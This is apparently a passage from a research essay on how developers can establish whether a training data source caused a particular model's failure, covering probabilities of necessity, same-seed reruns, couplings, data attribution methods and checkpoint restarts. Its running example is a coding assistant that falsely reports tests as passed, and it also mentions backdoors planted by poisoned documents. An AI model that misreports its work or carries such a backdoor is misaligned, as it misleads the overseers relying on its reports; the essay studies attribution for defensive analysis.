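Training runs fit this description if we identify a run by its seed but let rounding and machine timing vary. The same seed could produce a failing model on some attempts and a sound one on others. We can extend Tian and Pearl's method to cover this case. We first use the failure to infer what we can about the seed, and then average the chance that a run with such a seed would have produced a sound model without the threads.

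If every seed has a 60% chance of failure with the threads and a 45% chance without them, we learn nothing about the seed from the failure. The probability of necessity (PN) is therefore the chance of a sound model without the threads, which is 55%.

Now suppose seeds come in two equally common kinds. One kind fails 90% of the time with the threads and 80% without them, and the other fails 30% of the time with them and 10% without them. The overall rates are still 60% and 45%. But three quarters of the failures with threads come from the more fragile seeds, which would probably have failed anyway. PN is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 37.5%.

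The same two rates are therefore compatible with both 55% and 37.5%, depending on how the chances vary between seeds. In both versions, the threads raise the chance of failure for every seed, so Papineau's definition would make them a cause of the failure in every failing model that had them. Someone who says that the threads "probably" caused the failure should say whether they mean that the threads raised its chance or that the model would have been sound without them.

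### Facts that narrow the interval

Better estimates of the two rates don't remove the interval. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg give the example of Ann, who takes an aspirin and loses her headache. In a very large, well-run trial, 30% of people recovered with aspirin and 12% without it. These figures are all Ann needs to decide whether to take an aspirin. Once she has recovered, however, they show only that the probability that the aspirin caused her recovery is between 0.6 and 1. A bigger trial wouldn't narrow this interval, because nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without aspirin.

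Unlike doctors, engineers can sometimes repeat a run with the same random choices. When they can't, they need to know more about the run they have.

Even the interval applies to Ann only if she is comparable with the people in the trial and her decision to take the aspirin carries no hidden information about her condition, as it would if she took one only when she felt very ill. A deployed model is often not comparable with the models used to measure failure rates. Those models may be much smaller, or the developers may have chosen the deployed model because it looked best among several runs.

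It can help to know the individual's circumstances before the cause acted, or what happened between the cause and the effect. Dawid, Musio and Murtas begin with a characteristic that half of the people in a trial have. Among those who have it, 60% recover with treatment and 12% without. Among the others, 12% recover with treatment and 24% without. If we ignore the characteristic, the overall rates of 36% and 18% put the probability that treatment caused Ann's recovery between 0.5 and 1. If she has the characteristic, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1, and if she doesn't, from 0 to 1. If we know the rates for each group but not which group Ann is in, the lower bound still rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

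For a model, a suitable fact would be something about the run that the source could not have affected. Suppose the threads enter the data only in the second half of training, and the developers test a checkpoint from just before that point. In half of all runs, the model already exaggerates its results. These runs go on to fail 85% of the time with or without the threads. The other runs fail 35% of the time with the threads and 5% without them. The overall rates are again 60% and 45%, but PN now depends heavily on what the checkpoint showed:

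| What the developers know about the earlier checkpoint | Bounds on PN |
|---|---|
| Nothing, for any run | 0.25 to 0.92 |
| The rates for both kinds of run, but not which kind this was | 0.25 to 0.42 |
| This model already exaggerated | 0 to 0.18 |
| This model did not exaggerate | 0.86 to 1 |

One test on an old checkpoint could thus resolve an inconclusive case. Learning the rates for both kinds of run takes more compute, because it requires many runs of each.

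Data on an intermediate step can also narrow the bounds on PN. At the first company described earlier, failure rates of 50% with the threads and 10% with neither source give a PN between 0.8 and 1. But one in ten of the failing models never learned the posters' habit. If the threads can cause the failure only through that habit, they made no difference to those models, so the upper bound drops to 0.9. In a similar calculation for Ann, Dawid and colleagues lower the upper bound from 1 to 0.76.

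Of the models that learn the habit, 90% fail. If the developers also know that their own model had learned it, PN is between 0.89 and 1. If the model had not learned it, PN is 0.

Tian and Pearl recommend using the most specific facts for which reliable data exist. They report that the statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark suggested that courts should consider only people who share the plaintiff's characteristics. Tian and Pearl reply that, taken to the extreme, this would make PN always 0 or 1, and no data could tell us which. Developers would have the same problem if they kept adding facts until the interval disappeared, because a complete description of a training run fits no other run. A checkpoint test that they can repeat across many runs is much more useful.

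### Twenty runs of each version

All these bounds treat the failure rates as known exactly. Suppose instead that the developers train 20 models with the threads, of which 12 fail, and 20 without them, of which 9 fail. The observed rates are still 60% and 45%, but the usual 95% confidence intervals are about 36% to 81% and 23% to 68%.

The difference of 15 points has a margin of error of about 31 points, so the developers can't be sure that the threads raise the failure rate. They would estimate the lower bound on PN at 0.25, but its true value could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.59. They would need around 200 runs of each version to reduce the margin of error to 10 points.

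In the contrast case, 12 failures against 3 are good evidence that the threads raise the failure rate. But the estimated lower bound of 0.75 is still imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.25 to 0.92. Dawid and colleagues describe the result of such an analysis as an uncertain interval that contains a probability. More runs make the ends of that interval more certain but don't move them closer together.

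### Doubled risk in court

Courts have had to draw conclusions about individuals from this kind of evidence for decades. *Differential Etiology* explains that someone who sues over a toxic exposure must prove both *general causation*, that the exposure can cause the type of injury they have, and *specific causation*, that it caused their injury. Much of the evidence for specific causation is the same group data that supports general causation.

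Ross, in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, describes the usual legal test. The injured party must show on the balance of probabilities that the harm would not have occurred but for the defendant's negligence, which means the probability of necessity (PN) must be above 0.5.

This is the basis of the doubled-risk rule. PN is at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk ratio, the rate with the exposure divided by the rate without it. If RR is above 2, PN must be above 0.5. An American court reasoned this way in *Cook v. United States* (1982), which concerned people who developed a nerve disorder after a swine flu vaccination. The court wrote that a ratio above two means "a greater than 50% chance" that vaccination was responsible for a given case (quoted in Tortini 2011). The first edition of the *Reference Manual*, in 1994, linked the risk ratio to the same standard. According to Tortini, defence lawyers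 quickly embraced this as a reason to demand a ratio above two.

The bounds support the rule in only one direction. A ratio above two implies a PN above 0.5 if the data are sound and the person is comparable with the people in the study. But a ratio below two does not imply a PN below 0.5, as Robins and Greenland pointed out. In the running example, the ratio is 1.33, so a court that required doubling would reject the claim that the threads caused the failure, although PN could be as high as 0.92. In the contrast case, the ratio is 4 and the claim would succeed.

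Following Greenland and others, *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation* argues that courts must never require a doubled risk, because the requirement depends on biological assumptions that are not known to hold for any important disease. It accepts that a doubled risk can sometimes be enough to prove causation in law. Tortini calls Greenland's objections speculative and lists scientists who endorsed the rule. Their endorsements don't answer the mathematical point, because the rule needs monotonicity or something like it to exclude people whose risk did not double. Appeal courts have also disagreed with trial courts on this. In 1999, an appeal court rejected a "doubling dose" analysis in the litigation over the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

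Real data add further problems. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg discuss benfluorex, a diabetes drug that the French authorities withdrew after reports of heart valve disease. A study of more than a million diabetic patients found a risk ratio of 3.1 for hospital treatment. The study made only crude adjustments for other differences between patients, so the ratio is not a reliable basis for concluding that PN is at least 0.68 for a patient who took the drug and became ill.

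Some philosophers doubt that numbers like these should decide a case. In a standard example, a bus injures a pedestrian, and the only evidence is that the Blue Bus Company runs 65% of the buses on the route. Many people would not hold the company liable, even though it is probably responsible. Ross thinks refusing such evidence can also be unjust. Workers who developed the cancer mesothelioma had often breathed in asbestos while working for several employers. On a popular medical theory, a single fibre could cause the disease, so no worker could show which employer was responsible. A strict but-for test would have left them all without compensation, and British courts eventually made exceptions to it.

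Those exceptions determine who should pay when nobody can establish the cause. Developers explaining a failure don't have to decide on a cause, and can report that PN is between 0.25 and 0.92.

### Heatwaves and rare failures

Climate scientists ask whether a particular heatwave would have happened without greenhouse gas emissions. Hannart and colleagues have applied PN to a heatwave, together with the *probability of sufficiency* (PS). PS is the probability that adding the cause would produce the effect in a case where both are absent. Under exogeneity and monotonicity:

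PS = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

The probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) can differ greatly. Suppose a summer as hot as the one in question has a probability of 1 in 1,000 without the emissions and 1 in 100 with them. PN is then 0.9, so the heatwave would probably not have happened without the emissions. But PS is only about 0.009, because most summers are not that hot even with the emissions. Some climate scientists instead prefer a storyline approach, which starts from how the particular event developed.

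Tian and Pearl use the distinction between necessary and sufficient causes to explain why we blame a fire on the match rather than on the oxygen in the room. Both were necessary, but oxygen is nearly always present, so striking a match is usually enough to start a fire. Adding oxygen to a room is usually not enough, because people rarely strike matches.

For the forum threads, PS under the same assumptions is 0.27 in the running example and 0.53 in the contrast case. The gap between PN and PS is largest for rare failures. If 2% of runs with the threads fail and no run without them does, PN is 1 and PS is 0.02. Developers who get a failing model in this case should still expect a sound one if they retrain with the threads in the data.

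## Repeating the run with the same random choices

Ann can't go back and sit through her headache without the aspirin, but developers seem able to run the equivalent test. They can retrain the deployed coding assistant with the same seed but without the forum threads in its data. If the new model reports its tests honestly, the threads apparently made the difference, and if it makes the same false reports, they apparently didn't. One extra run would give a yes-or-no answer instead of the interval from 0.25 to 0.92.

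Such a rerun tests the *same-seed counterfactual*, which is what the run would have produced if one factor had been different and the random choices had stayed the same. Researchers have developed ways to predict the result without doing the second run. It is hard to define what counts as keeping the same random choices when the data has changed.

### Predicting one model instead of the average

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give each training example a weight, which is 1 if the example is in the data and 0 if it isn't. A list of weights w then describes a dataset, and f(w) is some measurement of the model trained on it, such as its error on a test question. An attribution method supplies a prediction f̂(w) that is cheaper than training. Because training is random, f(w) differs between runs, and the average squared error of the prediction has two parts:

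E[(f̂(w) − f(w))²] = (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + E[(f(w) − E[f(w)])²]

The squared gap between the prediction and the average result is the *reducible* error, and a good enough method can bring it to zero. The remaining error is the variance between runs on the same data, which is *irreducible*.

For the coding assistant, let f be 1 if the model fails and 0 if it is sound. Without the threads, 45% of runs fail, so the best possible prediction is 0.45. This prediction has no reducible error, but its irreducible error is 0.45 × 0.55, or about 0.25, which is almost the error of predicting a fair coin flip. A method could therefore describe the recipe perfectly and still be nearly useless for the deployed model.

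Ilyas and Engstrom remove the irreducible error by fixing the initial weights, the data order and all other randomness. Each dataset then produces one model, so f(w) has one value. They call predicting that value *single-model data attribution*. Anyone who could do this perfectly could also answer type-level questions by averaging the predictions over many seeds. The reverse doesn't work, because an average over seeds doesn't reveal the result for any one of them.

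Their method works backwards through the training run from the finished model. At each update, it calculates how slightly changing each example's weight would have affected the final measurement. This gives every example a slope. To predict the effect of deleting a group of examples, the method adds up their slopes and reverses the sign.

The method was tested by deleting a random 1% of the data, retraining with the same random choices, and comparing the actual errors with the predicted ones, over many random deletions. For a small image classifier (a ResNet-9) trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation averaged 0.96, against 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a small Google language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, and earlier methods did no better than guessing. The comparison is slightly unfair to those methods, which are designed to predict the average over runs.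 But correlations this high show that, for some training recipes, it is possible to predict what one particular run would have produced from slightly different data.

### From one per cent to a whole source

The predictions became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom deleted larger shares of the data, up to 20%. A slope describes the effect of a small change, and the true effect curves away from it as the change grows.

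Deleting a whole forum is a much bigger change than deleting a random 1% of a model's data, even if the forum supplies less than 1% of the data. The random deletion leaves about 99% of the forum's threads, so the model can still learn what they teach, while deleting the forum removes them all. When Tice and colleagues added aligned documents that made up only about 1% of the data, misaligned choices fell sharply. Accurate predictions for random deletions are no evidence that the slopes would predict an effect that large.

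The method also requires *smooth* training, in which small changes to the weights of the examples change the slopes only slightly. Ilyas and Engstrom say that many standard training routines aren't smooth. Engineers can often find a similar routine that is, although this can take work. They can also train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but the method then leaves out the data from those steps. These remedies are of little use if a model is already deployed and its routine wasn't smooth, because a smoother routine would have produced a different model, and the slopes would apply to that model instead.

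For a single measurement, the calculation takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Developers who already suspect the threads would do better to retrain once without them. The slopes are more useful when developers don't know what to suspect, because one calculation covers every example in the data.

### Adding up contributions within the actual run

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) also attributes the behaviour of one specific model, but without a second run. It starts from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit. Each player receives a weighted average of what they would add to every possible group of the other players. The usual way of applying this rule to training data requires retraining on a great many subsets, and the result describes an example's average contribution to models of that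 kind.

In-Run Data Shapley divides up a single run instead. At each update, it measures how much each example in the batch changed the model's error on a chosen test text, starting from the weights that the model had at that moment. In the simplest approximation, the contribution of example z at step t is

−ηₜ × (gradient for the test text · gradient for z)

Here ηₜ is the learning rate, and a gradient measures how a small change in each weight affects the error on a text. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on z lowers the error on the test text, and the contribution is negative. The contributions of all examples over all steps add up to approximately the total change in this error during training. Wang and colleagues report that the fastest version adds almost nothing to the training time. They developed it for plain gradient descent, and *In-Run Data Shapley for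 Adam Optimizer* (2026) extends it to Adam, another popular rule for updating the weights.

Before every update, the calculation goes back to the actual weights, which the threads helped to produce, so it never follows a run without those threads. Wang and colleagues therefore give a misleading reading of the total when they suggest treating it as the change in error that would have occurred if the run had used only part of the data.

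The difference matters when one source has an effect that a later source would otherwise have had. Suppose the threads lower the model's error on a typical false report by 3 units, which makes such reports more likely. Dialogues later in training lower it by only another 0.5, because little is left to learn. Without the threads, the dialogues would have lowered it by 3.2. In-Run Data Shapley attributes 3 of the 3.5 units to the threads. But if a model fails whenever the total reduction reaches 3 units, this one would have failed without the threads too.

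The method is a reasonable guide to which source this model learned the habit from, which is close to what Fenton-Glynn's definition is meant to capture. But the developers can't use it to determine whether leaving out the threads would have prevented the failure. A same-seed rerun tests only that, so it isn't a reliable way to identify the source.

### Why the seed is not enough

For the question of prevention, a rerun still looks like the obvious test. There is an objection to it, which runs as follows:

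1. Removing the threads changes the dataset that the random choices apply to. Someone therefore has to say which choices in the altered run correspond to which choices in the actual run. A rule that does this is a *coupling*.
2. More than one coupling is reasonable.
3. Reasonable couplings can give different verdicts on the same model.
4. Nothing that happened in the actual run settles which coupling is correct.

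If this is right, the claim that the model would have been sound "with the same random choices" is incomplete, and a rerun tests only one way to complete it.

Developers who reuse the seed still need a coupling. Suppose the software picks the next document by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and going that far down a list. With 1,000 documents, a draw of 0.62 selects number 620. If the developers delete 100 threads from the top of the list, the same draw selects number 558 of the remaining 900, which was number 658 before. The generator produces the same numbers, but they now select different documents. Within a few draws, the new order may have little in common with the old one.

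Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, explicitly state a different rule. They remove an example from the update in which it occurred, keep the initial weights and all the other batches, and let the later weights change as a result. The same text can then have different effects depending on when the model trained on it. For instance, an early document about quantum computing matters less if the model later trains on many similar ones. Ilyas and Engstrom also keep the batches unchanged and give the deleted examples a weight of zero.

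Removing a whole source under this rule leaves gaps in the batches. Some batches might lose a tenth of their documents and others half. If the software averages over the documents in a batch, each remaining document counts for more, and if it sums over them, the update shrinks. Developers could instead pack the remaining documents into full batches, in their original order. The run would then have fewer updates, and each document would be used at a slightly different learning rate. Developers could also fill the gaps with textbooks, but they would have to decide where to put each chapter. Each procedure preserves something about the original run that the others change.

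### One pair of failure rates, three answers

The choice can matter a great deal even if everyone agrees on the failure rates. Suppose each possible run, with or without the threads, has a luck score, and the scores in each group are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A run with the threads fails if its score is below 0.60, and a run without them fails if its score is below 0.45. This reproduces the two failure rates of the running example, but the rates don't determine which run without the threads is paired with which run with them.

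Under an *aligned* coupling, partners have the same score. Runs scoring between 0.45 and 0.60 fail only with the threads. These are 15% of all runs, or a quarter of the 60% that fail with the threads. Under an *independent* coupling, the partner's score is a fresh draw, so 55% of the failing models have a partner that doesn't fail. Under an *opposed* coupling, a run with score u has a partner with score 1 − u, which fails if u is above 0.55, so only runs scoring between 0.55 and 0.60 fail both with and without the threads. The same calculation works for the contrast case, where 15% of runs fail without the threads.

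| Coupling | Runs that fail only with the threads | Probability of necessity | Probability of necessity, contrast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 15% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Independent | 33% | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Opposed | 55% | 0.92 | 1 |

The aligned and opposed couplings give the two ends of the interval derived earlier from the failure rates alone. Part of that interval's width may therefore reflect an unanswered question about what "the same run without the threads" means, although the interval is usually taken to measure ignorance about which runs the threads affect.

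A single model can also get opposite verdicts. If the deployed model scored 0.30, its aligned partner also scores 0.30 and fails, since that is below 0.45. Its opposed partner scores 0.70 and is sound.

Real runs have no luck scores, and an opposed coupling isn't a natural way to repeat a run. But using the same batches doesn't guarantee an aligned coupling of the outcomes. It keeps the inputs of the two runs as similar as possible, and the outcomes stay similar only if training doesn't magnify the remaining differences.

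### How easily the match breaks

Training often magnifies tiny numerical differences. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* describes an experiment that trained an image classifier twice with the same settings for every source of randomness. The second run changed one initial weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent, such as from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After three passes through the data, one network classified 41% of the test images correctly and the other 31%. Both eventually reached about 90% accuracy, but they were different networks.

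They repeated this 100 times, choosing a random weight each time. On average, two of the resulting networks disagreed on 10.6% of the test images. Networks that differed in all their random choices disagreed on 10.7%. For a small language model, the figures were 17.7% and 17.4%. So in these experiments, changing one digit in one weight led to about as much disagreement as changing all the random choices.

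The effect isn't universal. On a much easier task, recognising handwritten digits, the one-digit change produced about half as much disagreement as full randomness (0.30% against 0.56%). In linear models, which have no hidden layers, it changed no predictions. But deleting the threads is a far larger change than one digit, and it affects the weights from the first batch that contained one.

Hardware can make a repeated run differ from the original even when the data are unchanged. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fixed the seeds of a larger image classifier and let only the rounding on the graphics processors vary. Pairs of the resulting networks disagreed on 14.68% of test images. When they made the rounding repeatable and varied the seeds instead, pairs disagreed on 14.89%. Keeping the seed on ordinary hardware therefore preserves very little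 of the run. Making the rounding repeatable took extra processor time, and the amount depended heavily on the network and the chip. One network needed only 1% more time, while another needed about seven and a half times as much.

Zhuang and colleagues also trained networks on TPUs, Google's specialised chips, which carry out the same calculation identically every time. They put all 50,000 training images into one batch, so the order of the images made no mathematical difference. Networks trained on differently ordered images still made different predictions, because the order affected the rounding. Rounding is therefore a problem even for the rule of keeping every batch. Multiplying a thread's contribution by zero is mathematically the same as deleting the thread from the batch, but the two could produce different models if they lead the chip to group its additions differently.

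Some stages of training are less sensitive. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a network partway through training, altered one slightly, and trained both with identical random choices from then on. Altering a single weight made the copies diverge when it was done very early in training, but not when it was done a little later. They judged divergence mainly by averaging the two networks' weights in varying proportions and checking whether the error rose in between. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) similarly finds that a change of about one ten-millionth has far more effect early in training than later.

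This seems to conflict with *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, where final accuracy varied almost as much when the randomness began after 50 of 500 passes as when it was present from the start. But those runs kept receiving new random choices after that point, whereas Kwok and colleagues made one small change and kept everything else the same. Deleting a source that appears throughout the data is more like the continual disturbance, while deleting one that appears only in a late stage may leave the two runs comparable for longer.

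In experiments by Kwok and colleagues, pretrained networks were far more stable, though this varied between tasks, and more pretraining made some language models less stable. Raising the learning rate more gradually at the start of training also helped. Ilyas and Engstrom chose smooth training recipes and started their Gemma experiment from a pretrained model, which probably explains how they can predict individual runs so well when changing a single digit can derail others. Same-seed conclusions are therefore more reliable for fine-tuning data than for text used from the start of pretraining.

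Disagreement on individual photographs also overstates the problem for many failures. Jordan found that networks that make different mistakes can have nearly identical error rates. If a failure appears in almost every run without the source, or in almost none, even a coupling that alters everything else will rarely change the conclusion. The coupling matters most for failures that depend on the seed, which are the ones developers wanted a same-seed rerun for.

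### When the model writes its own training data

In reinforcement learning, the assistant trains on its own answers, so if the threads changed how it wrote, they also changed its later training data. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes two counterfactuals for such cases. In *replay*, the altered model trains on the later data from the original run, while in *recollection*, it generates its own later data. The two are equivalent if later data doesn't depend on the model, as in ordinary pretraining.

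The difference can reverse a verdict. Suppose the assistant makes false reports in 24% of tasks before reinforcement learning, and would have made them in 8% without the threads. The scoring software penalises false reports, and because the assistant makes so many, training corrects it often and its rate falls by three quarters, to 6%. If the threshold is 5%, it still fails.

Replay gives the model without the threads the same corrected answers. If its rate also falls by three quarters, from 8% to 2%, the threads seem to have caused the failure. In re-collection, that model writes few false reports, so it receives little correction. If its rate falls by only an eighth, from 8% to 7%, it would have failed anyway, by a slightly larger margin.

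Rege constructs an example in which the effects of replay and recollection have opposite signs, using a simple learner that chooses between two options with uncertain rewards. He also proves that researchers cannot, in general, calculate the effect of recollection from replays, even if they know how the learner would respond to every possible fixed sequence of later data, because they still don't know how the altered learner would have changed the data. If the learner affects later data only through its own choices, and the probabilities of those choices are known, researchers can recover the effect by reweighting the recorded data. This works only if the original learner had some chance of making every choice that the altered one would make.

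Recollection is the right counterfactual for determining whether leaving out the threads would have prevented the failure. Developers who had left them out would not have had the old answers to train on, and those answers carry some of the threads' influence into the supposedly thread-free run. Replay serves the narrower purpose of isolating the part of the effect that doesn't pass through the model's own writing.

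Collecting the samples again brings back the coupling problem in a severe form, because the altered model has to draw new tokens. Suppose the software lays the probabilities of the possible tokens end to end between 0 and 1, then picks the token whose interval contains a random number. The actual model gives "passed" a probability of 0.75 and "untested" 0.25, so it writes "passed" when the random number is 0.70. The altered model gives them 0.65 and 0.35, so it writes "untested" with the same number.

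If the software listed "untested" first, "passed" would cover the range from 0.25 to 1 in the actual model and from 0.35 to 1 in the altered one. A draw of 0.70 would then produce "passed" both times. The order of the list affects neither the probabilities nor what the model learned from the threads, but it determines whether the two answers match. Once one word differs, the rest of the answer, its score and the next update may differ too.

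Rege avoids this by not matching the later choices. He fixes what happened up to and including the data under study, then averages over everything the altered learner might have done afterwards. This gives an expected result, such as a chance of failure, instead of the yes or no that seemed possible with the rerun.

### Choosing a coupling, or doing without one

A defender of same-seed reruns can reject the objection's last premise and use whichever coupling stays closest to what happened, much as Lewis considers the possible worlds most like ours. In practice, the defender would keep the initial weights and every batch and remove only the threads, as Wang, Song and colleagues do for single examples. This rule is definite enough to carry out, and it is consistent with the idea that only the source should change.

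But closeness doesn't always determine which run to use for comparison. Half-empty batches preserve the timing of the remaining documents, while full batches preserve the normal size of an update, and it isn't obvious which is the smaller departure. Also, if the developers had decided against the threads, they would have run the ordinary program on the smaller dataset, with a different shuffle, rather than the closest run. Someone who asks what that decision would have led to may care more about the ordinary program than about a run with half-empty batches, which nobody would have trained.

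Another reply is to try several couplings and report how the verdicts vary. The developers might retrain 20 times without the threads and find 11 sound models. But if each of these runs used unrelated random choices, the developers would only have estimated again how often runs without the threads are sound (55%), and would have learned nothing about their own model.

The variants need to stay near the actual run. For example, the developers could keep the initial weights and the order of the remaining documents, and vary only how they fill the gaps. Suppose 18 of 20 such runs give sound models, while 55% of all runs without the threads do. That would be good evidence that something specific to this run made the threads matter. If instead about 55% of the variants gave sound models, knowing the starting weights and document order would barely help predict the outcome, and the probability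 of necessity would be about 0.55 under any of these couplings. A single rerun couldn't distinguish these situations, because it would probably produce a sound model in both.

The most cautious reply is to accept only verdicts that hold under every coupling. This works well for a backdoor if no run without the poisoned documents connects the trigger with the attack, because every possible partner of the poisoned model then lacks the backdoor. In the contrast case, it supports the weaker claim that the threads *probably* made the difference, because the probability of necessity is at least 0.75 under every coupling.

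Requiring all couplings to agree yields neither verdict for the original failure rates. Some couplings pair the deployed model with a sound model and others with a failing one, and the probability of necessity can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.92, which includes values on either side of one half. To narrow that range, developers have to rule out some couplings, and they should name the one they used when they report a rerun. If a model trained with the same initial weights and batches but without the threads is sound, developers can report that as a finding for others to check. The rerun alone doesn't support the stronger claim that the deployed model would have been sound without the threads.

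## How the chance of failure changes during one run

To use a same-seed rerun, someone has to choose a coupling between the actual run and a hypothetical one. Ellery Eells's theory of token causation instead uses the actual history, tracing how the probability of the effect changed over time and, in particular, when the suspected cause occurred. Developers who kept checkpoints can estimate something similar by restarting training from each checkpoint as many times as their compute allows.

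### Eells's four verdicts

Eells set out the theory in 1991, in a chapter called *Token-level probabilistic causation*. Peressini (2017), in *Causation, Probability, and the Continuity Bind*, illustrates it with a badly putted golf ball that has a 25% chance of going into the hole. A squirrel then bumps the ball. Balls that squirrels bump go in only 5% of the time, but this bump sends the ball straight towards the hole, which raises its chance to 80%, and it goes in. The bump caused this ball to go in, even though squirrel bumps generally make that less likely.

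The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singular Causation and the Evolution of Probabilities in Time* gives Eells's four verdicts. Each compares the probability of the effect shortly before and shortly after the suspected cause:

- The effect happened *because of* the suspected cause if its probability was higher afterwards and stayed higher until the effect occurred.
- It happened *despite* the suspected cause if its probability was lower afterwards and rose only gradually from there.
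- It happened *independently of* the suspected cause if its probability was the same afterwards and rose only gradually from there.
- It happened *autonomously of* the suspected cause if its probability was higher afterwards but then, before the effect occurred, fell back to its earlier level or below.

In Peressini's version, "because of" also requires the probability to be high, and not merely higher than before.

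These verdicts can differ between cases that have the same general probabilities. In *Causal Factors, Inference and Explanation*, Sober compares a kicked golf ball with a plant sprayed with weedkiller. A kick usually lowers the ball's chance of going in, and weedkiller lowers the plant's chance of surviving, and these probabilities could be identical in the two cases. If the ball still goes in and the plant still survives, the ball may have gone in because of the kick, while the plant survived despite the weedkiller.

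### Continuing training many times

Suppose the developers of the coding assistant put all the forum threads into one short stretch halfway through training and save checkpoints just before and just after it. They then train many copies of each checkpoint to the end, with new random choices for every copy, and count how many fail. The copies of the earlier checkpoint train on other text instead of the threads.

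Of these earlier copies, 30% fail, compared with 70% of the copies made just after the threads. The share stays at or above 65% at every later checkpoint. On Eells's account, the deployed model therefore failed because of the threads.

In another version, the share again rises from 30% to 70%, then falls to 25% when the model trains on careful software documentation. Later the model trains on machine-written dialogues, the share rises again, and the model fails. This time it failed autonomously of the threads, because the documentation had undone the increase they caused before the model trained on the dialogues.

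Peressini also gives Eells's formulas for the degree to which each verdict holds. P⁻ is the probability just before the suspected cause, P⁺ is the probability just after it, and M is the lowest probability between the cause and the effect.

| Verdict | Formula | Share stays at 65% or above | Share later falls to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Because of | M − P⁻ | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| Despite | P⁻ − P⁺ | −0.40 | −0.40 |
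| Independently of | 1 − \|P⁻ − P⁺\| | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Autonomously of | P⁺ − M | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The scores are not shares of a total. The independence score is 0.60 in both columns because it depends only on the size of the first jump.

It matters that the earlier copies skip the threads, because a training recipe settles in advance that the threads will come, whereas nothing had settled in advance that a squirrel would run past. If the earlier copies trained on the threads as planned, their failure share would already include the threads' expected effect. Averaged over all the ways the stretch could go, the share after it would then equal the share before it, even if the threads were very harmful.

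It therefore helps to measure a third share, the share of the earlier copies that fail if they do train on the threads. Suppose it is 45%. The 30%, 45% and 70% then correspond to the golf ball's 25%, 5% and 80%. The rise from 30% to 45% is the average effect of the threads on runs with this history. The rise from 45% to 70% reflects how this particular stretch went, and might be due to bad luck with the threads or with other documents in the same batches. Eells avoids this ambiguity by holding the effect's other independent causes fixed. That isn't possible with a checkpoint, because its weights contain the effects of everything the model has trained on.

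This takes a lot of compute, though less than starting again. Running 20 copies from each of the two checkpoints would take as much compute as about 20 full runs, because each copy repeats only half of training. The difference between 30% and 70% would have a margin of error of about 28 points, which is small enough to show that the share rose but far too large to detect the smaller steps.

### Runs that share the same first half

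Unlike a failure rate, the share of failures among runs continued from a checkpoint covers only runs that had the same updates as the deployed model up to that checkpoint.

Adding facts about a run normally shrinks its reference class until only that run is left. Developers can avoid this by copying a checkpoint, which lets them start as many further runs with exactly the same past as they can pay for. Copying the weights also preserves any feature of the half-trained model that might matter, including those nobody thought to test. A test of whether the model exaggerates, for example, would only place it in one of two groups.

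Sober's Connecting Principle gave almost no support to blaming poisoned documents for a backdoor that they plant in only 1% of runs, but it can give strong support when applied to the narrower class. In a run that ends with the backdoor, a checkpoint from just after the poisoned documents might already respond to the trigger. If later training doesn't remove the backdoor, nearly all copies of that checkpoint will end with it. No copies of a checkpoint from before the poisoned documents will have it if they skip those documents.

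Even so, the developers can't tell from these shares whether the deployed model would have been sound without the threads. Given the history up to the earlier checkpoint, 45% of copies fail with the threads and 30% without them, so the probability of necessity could be anywhere from 0.33 to 1. To narrow this range, the developers would again need a coupling, this time for the random choices in the second half. Eells's verdict doesn't require one, because it depends on the shares rather than on matched pairs of runs.

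### When the outcome settles

A source can't raise the chance of failure much if, just before the model reaches it, nearly every possible continuation of the run already leads to failure. How much a source can raise that chance therefore depends partly on how early in training outcomes become fixed.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained image classifiers up to a chosen step, made two copies of each, and finished training the copies with different data orders and random image distortions. They compared the copies by mixing their final weights, as Kwok and colleagues later did, and counted training as stable from that step if the mixed networks' error stayed less than 2 percentage points above the two copies' average error. In that case, the two copies had reached the same low-error region, with no barrier on the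 straight line between them.

When the copies separated at the very start, only the smallest network was stable. For the others, error along the line rose to the level of random guessing, but they became stable early in training. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, this took 3% of training for ResNet-20 and 1.5% for VGG-16. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, it took 20% for ResNet-50 and 16% for Inception-v3. Copies made later have less time to drift apart, so the researchers repeated the test on the two CIFAR-10 networks with full-length training after the split, and the results were indistinguishable. *Model Merging* (2026) still relies on this finding and describes the outcome from then on as belonging to a fixed region.

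Frankle and colleagues kept supplying new randomness after the split, whereas Kwok and colleagues made a single change to measure how large a disturbance it takes to separate two copies. Altering a ResNet-20's weights by 0.01% of their initial scale at the start of training produced a large barrier. The same change had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only changes of about 10% of the initial scale produced any barrier. Rearranging the neurons didn't remove the barriers, which suggests that the copies computed different functions rather than the same function with their neurons in a different order.

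Fine-tuning was less predictable. Kwok and colleagues took checkpoints of BERT after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining and fine-tuned them on five language tasks. On two of the tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining was the most easily disturbed. When they fine-tuned OLMo, a larger language model, on mathematics problems, it was also less stable after longer pretraining.

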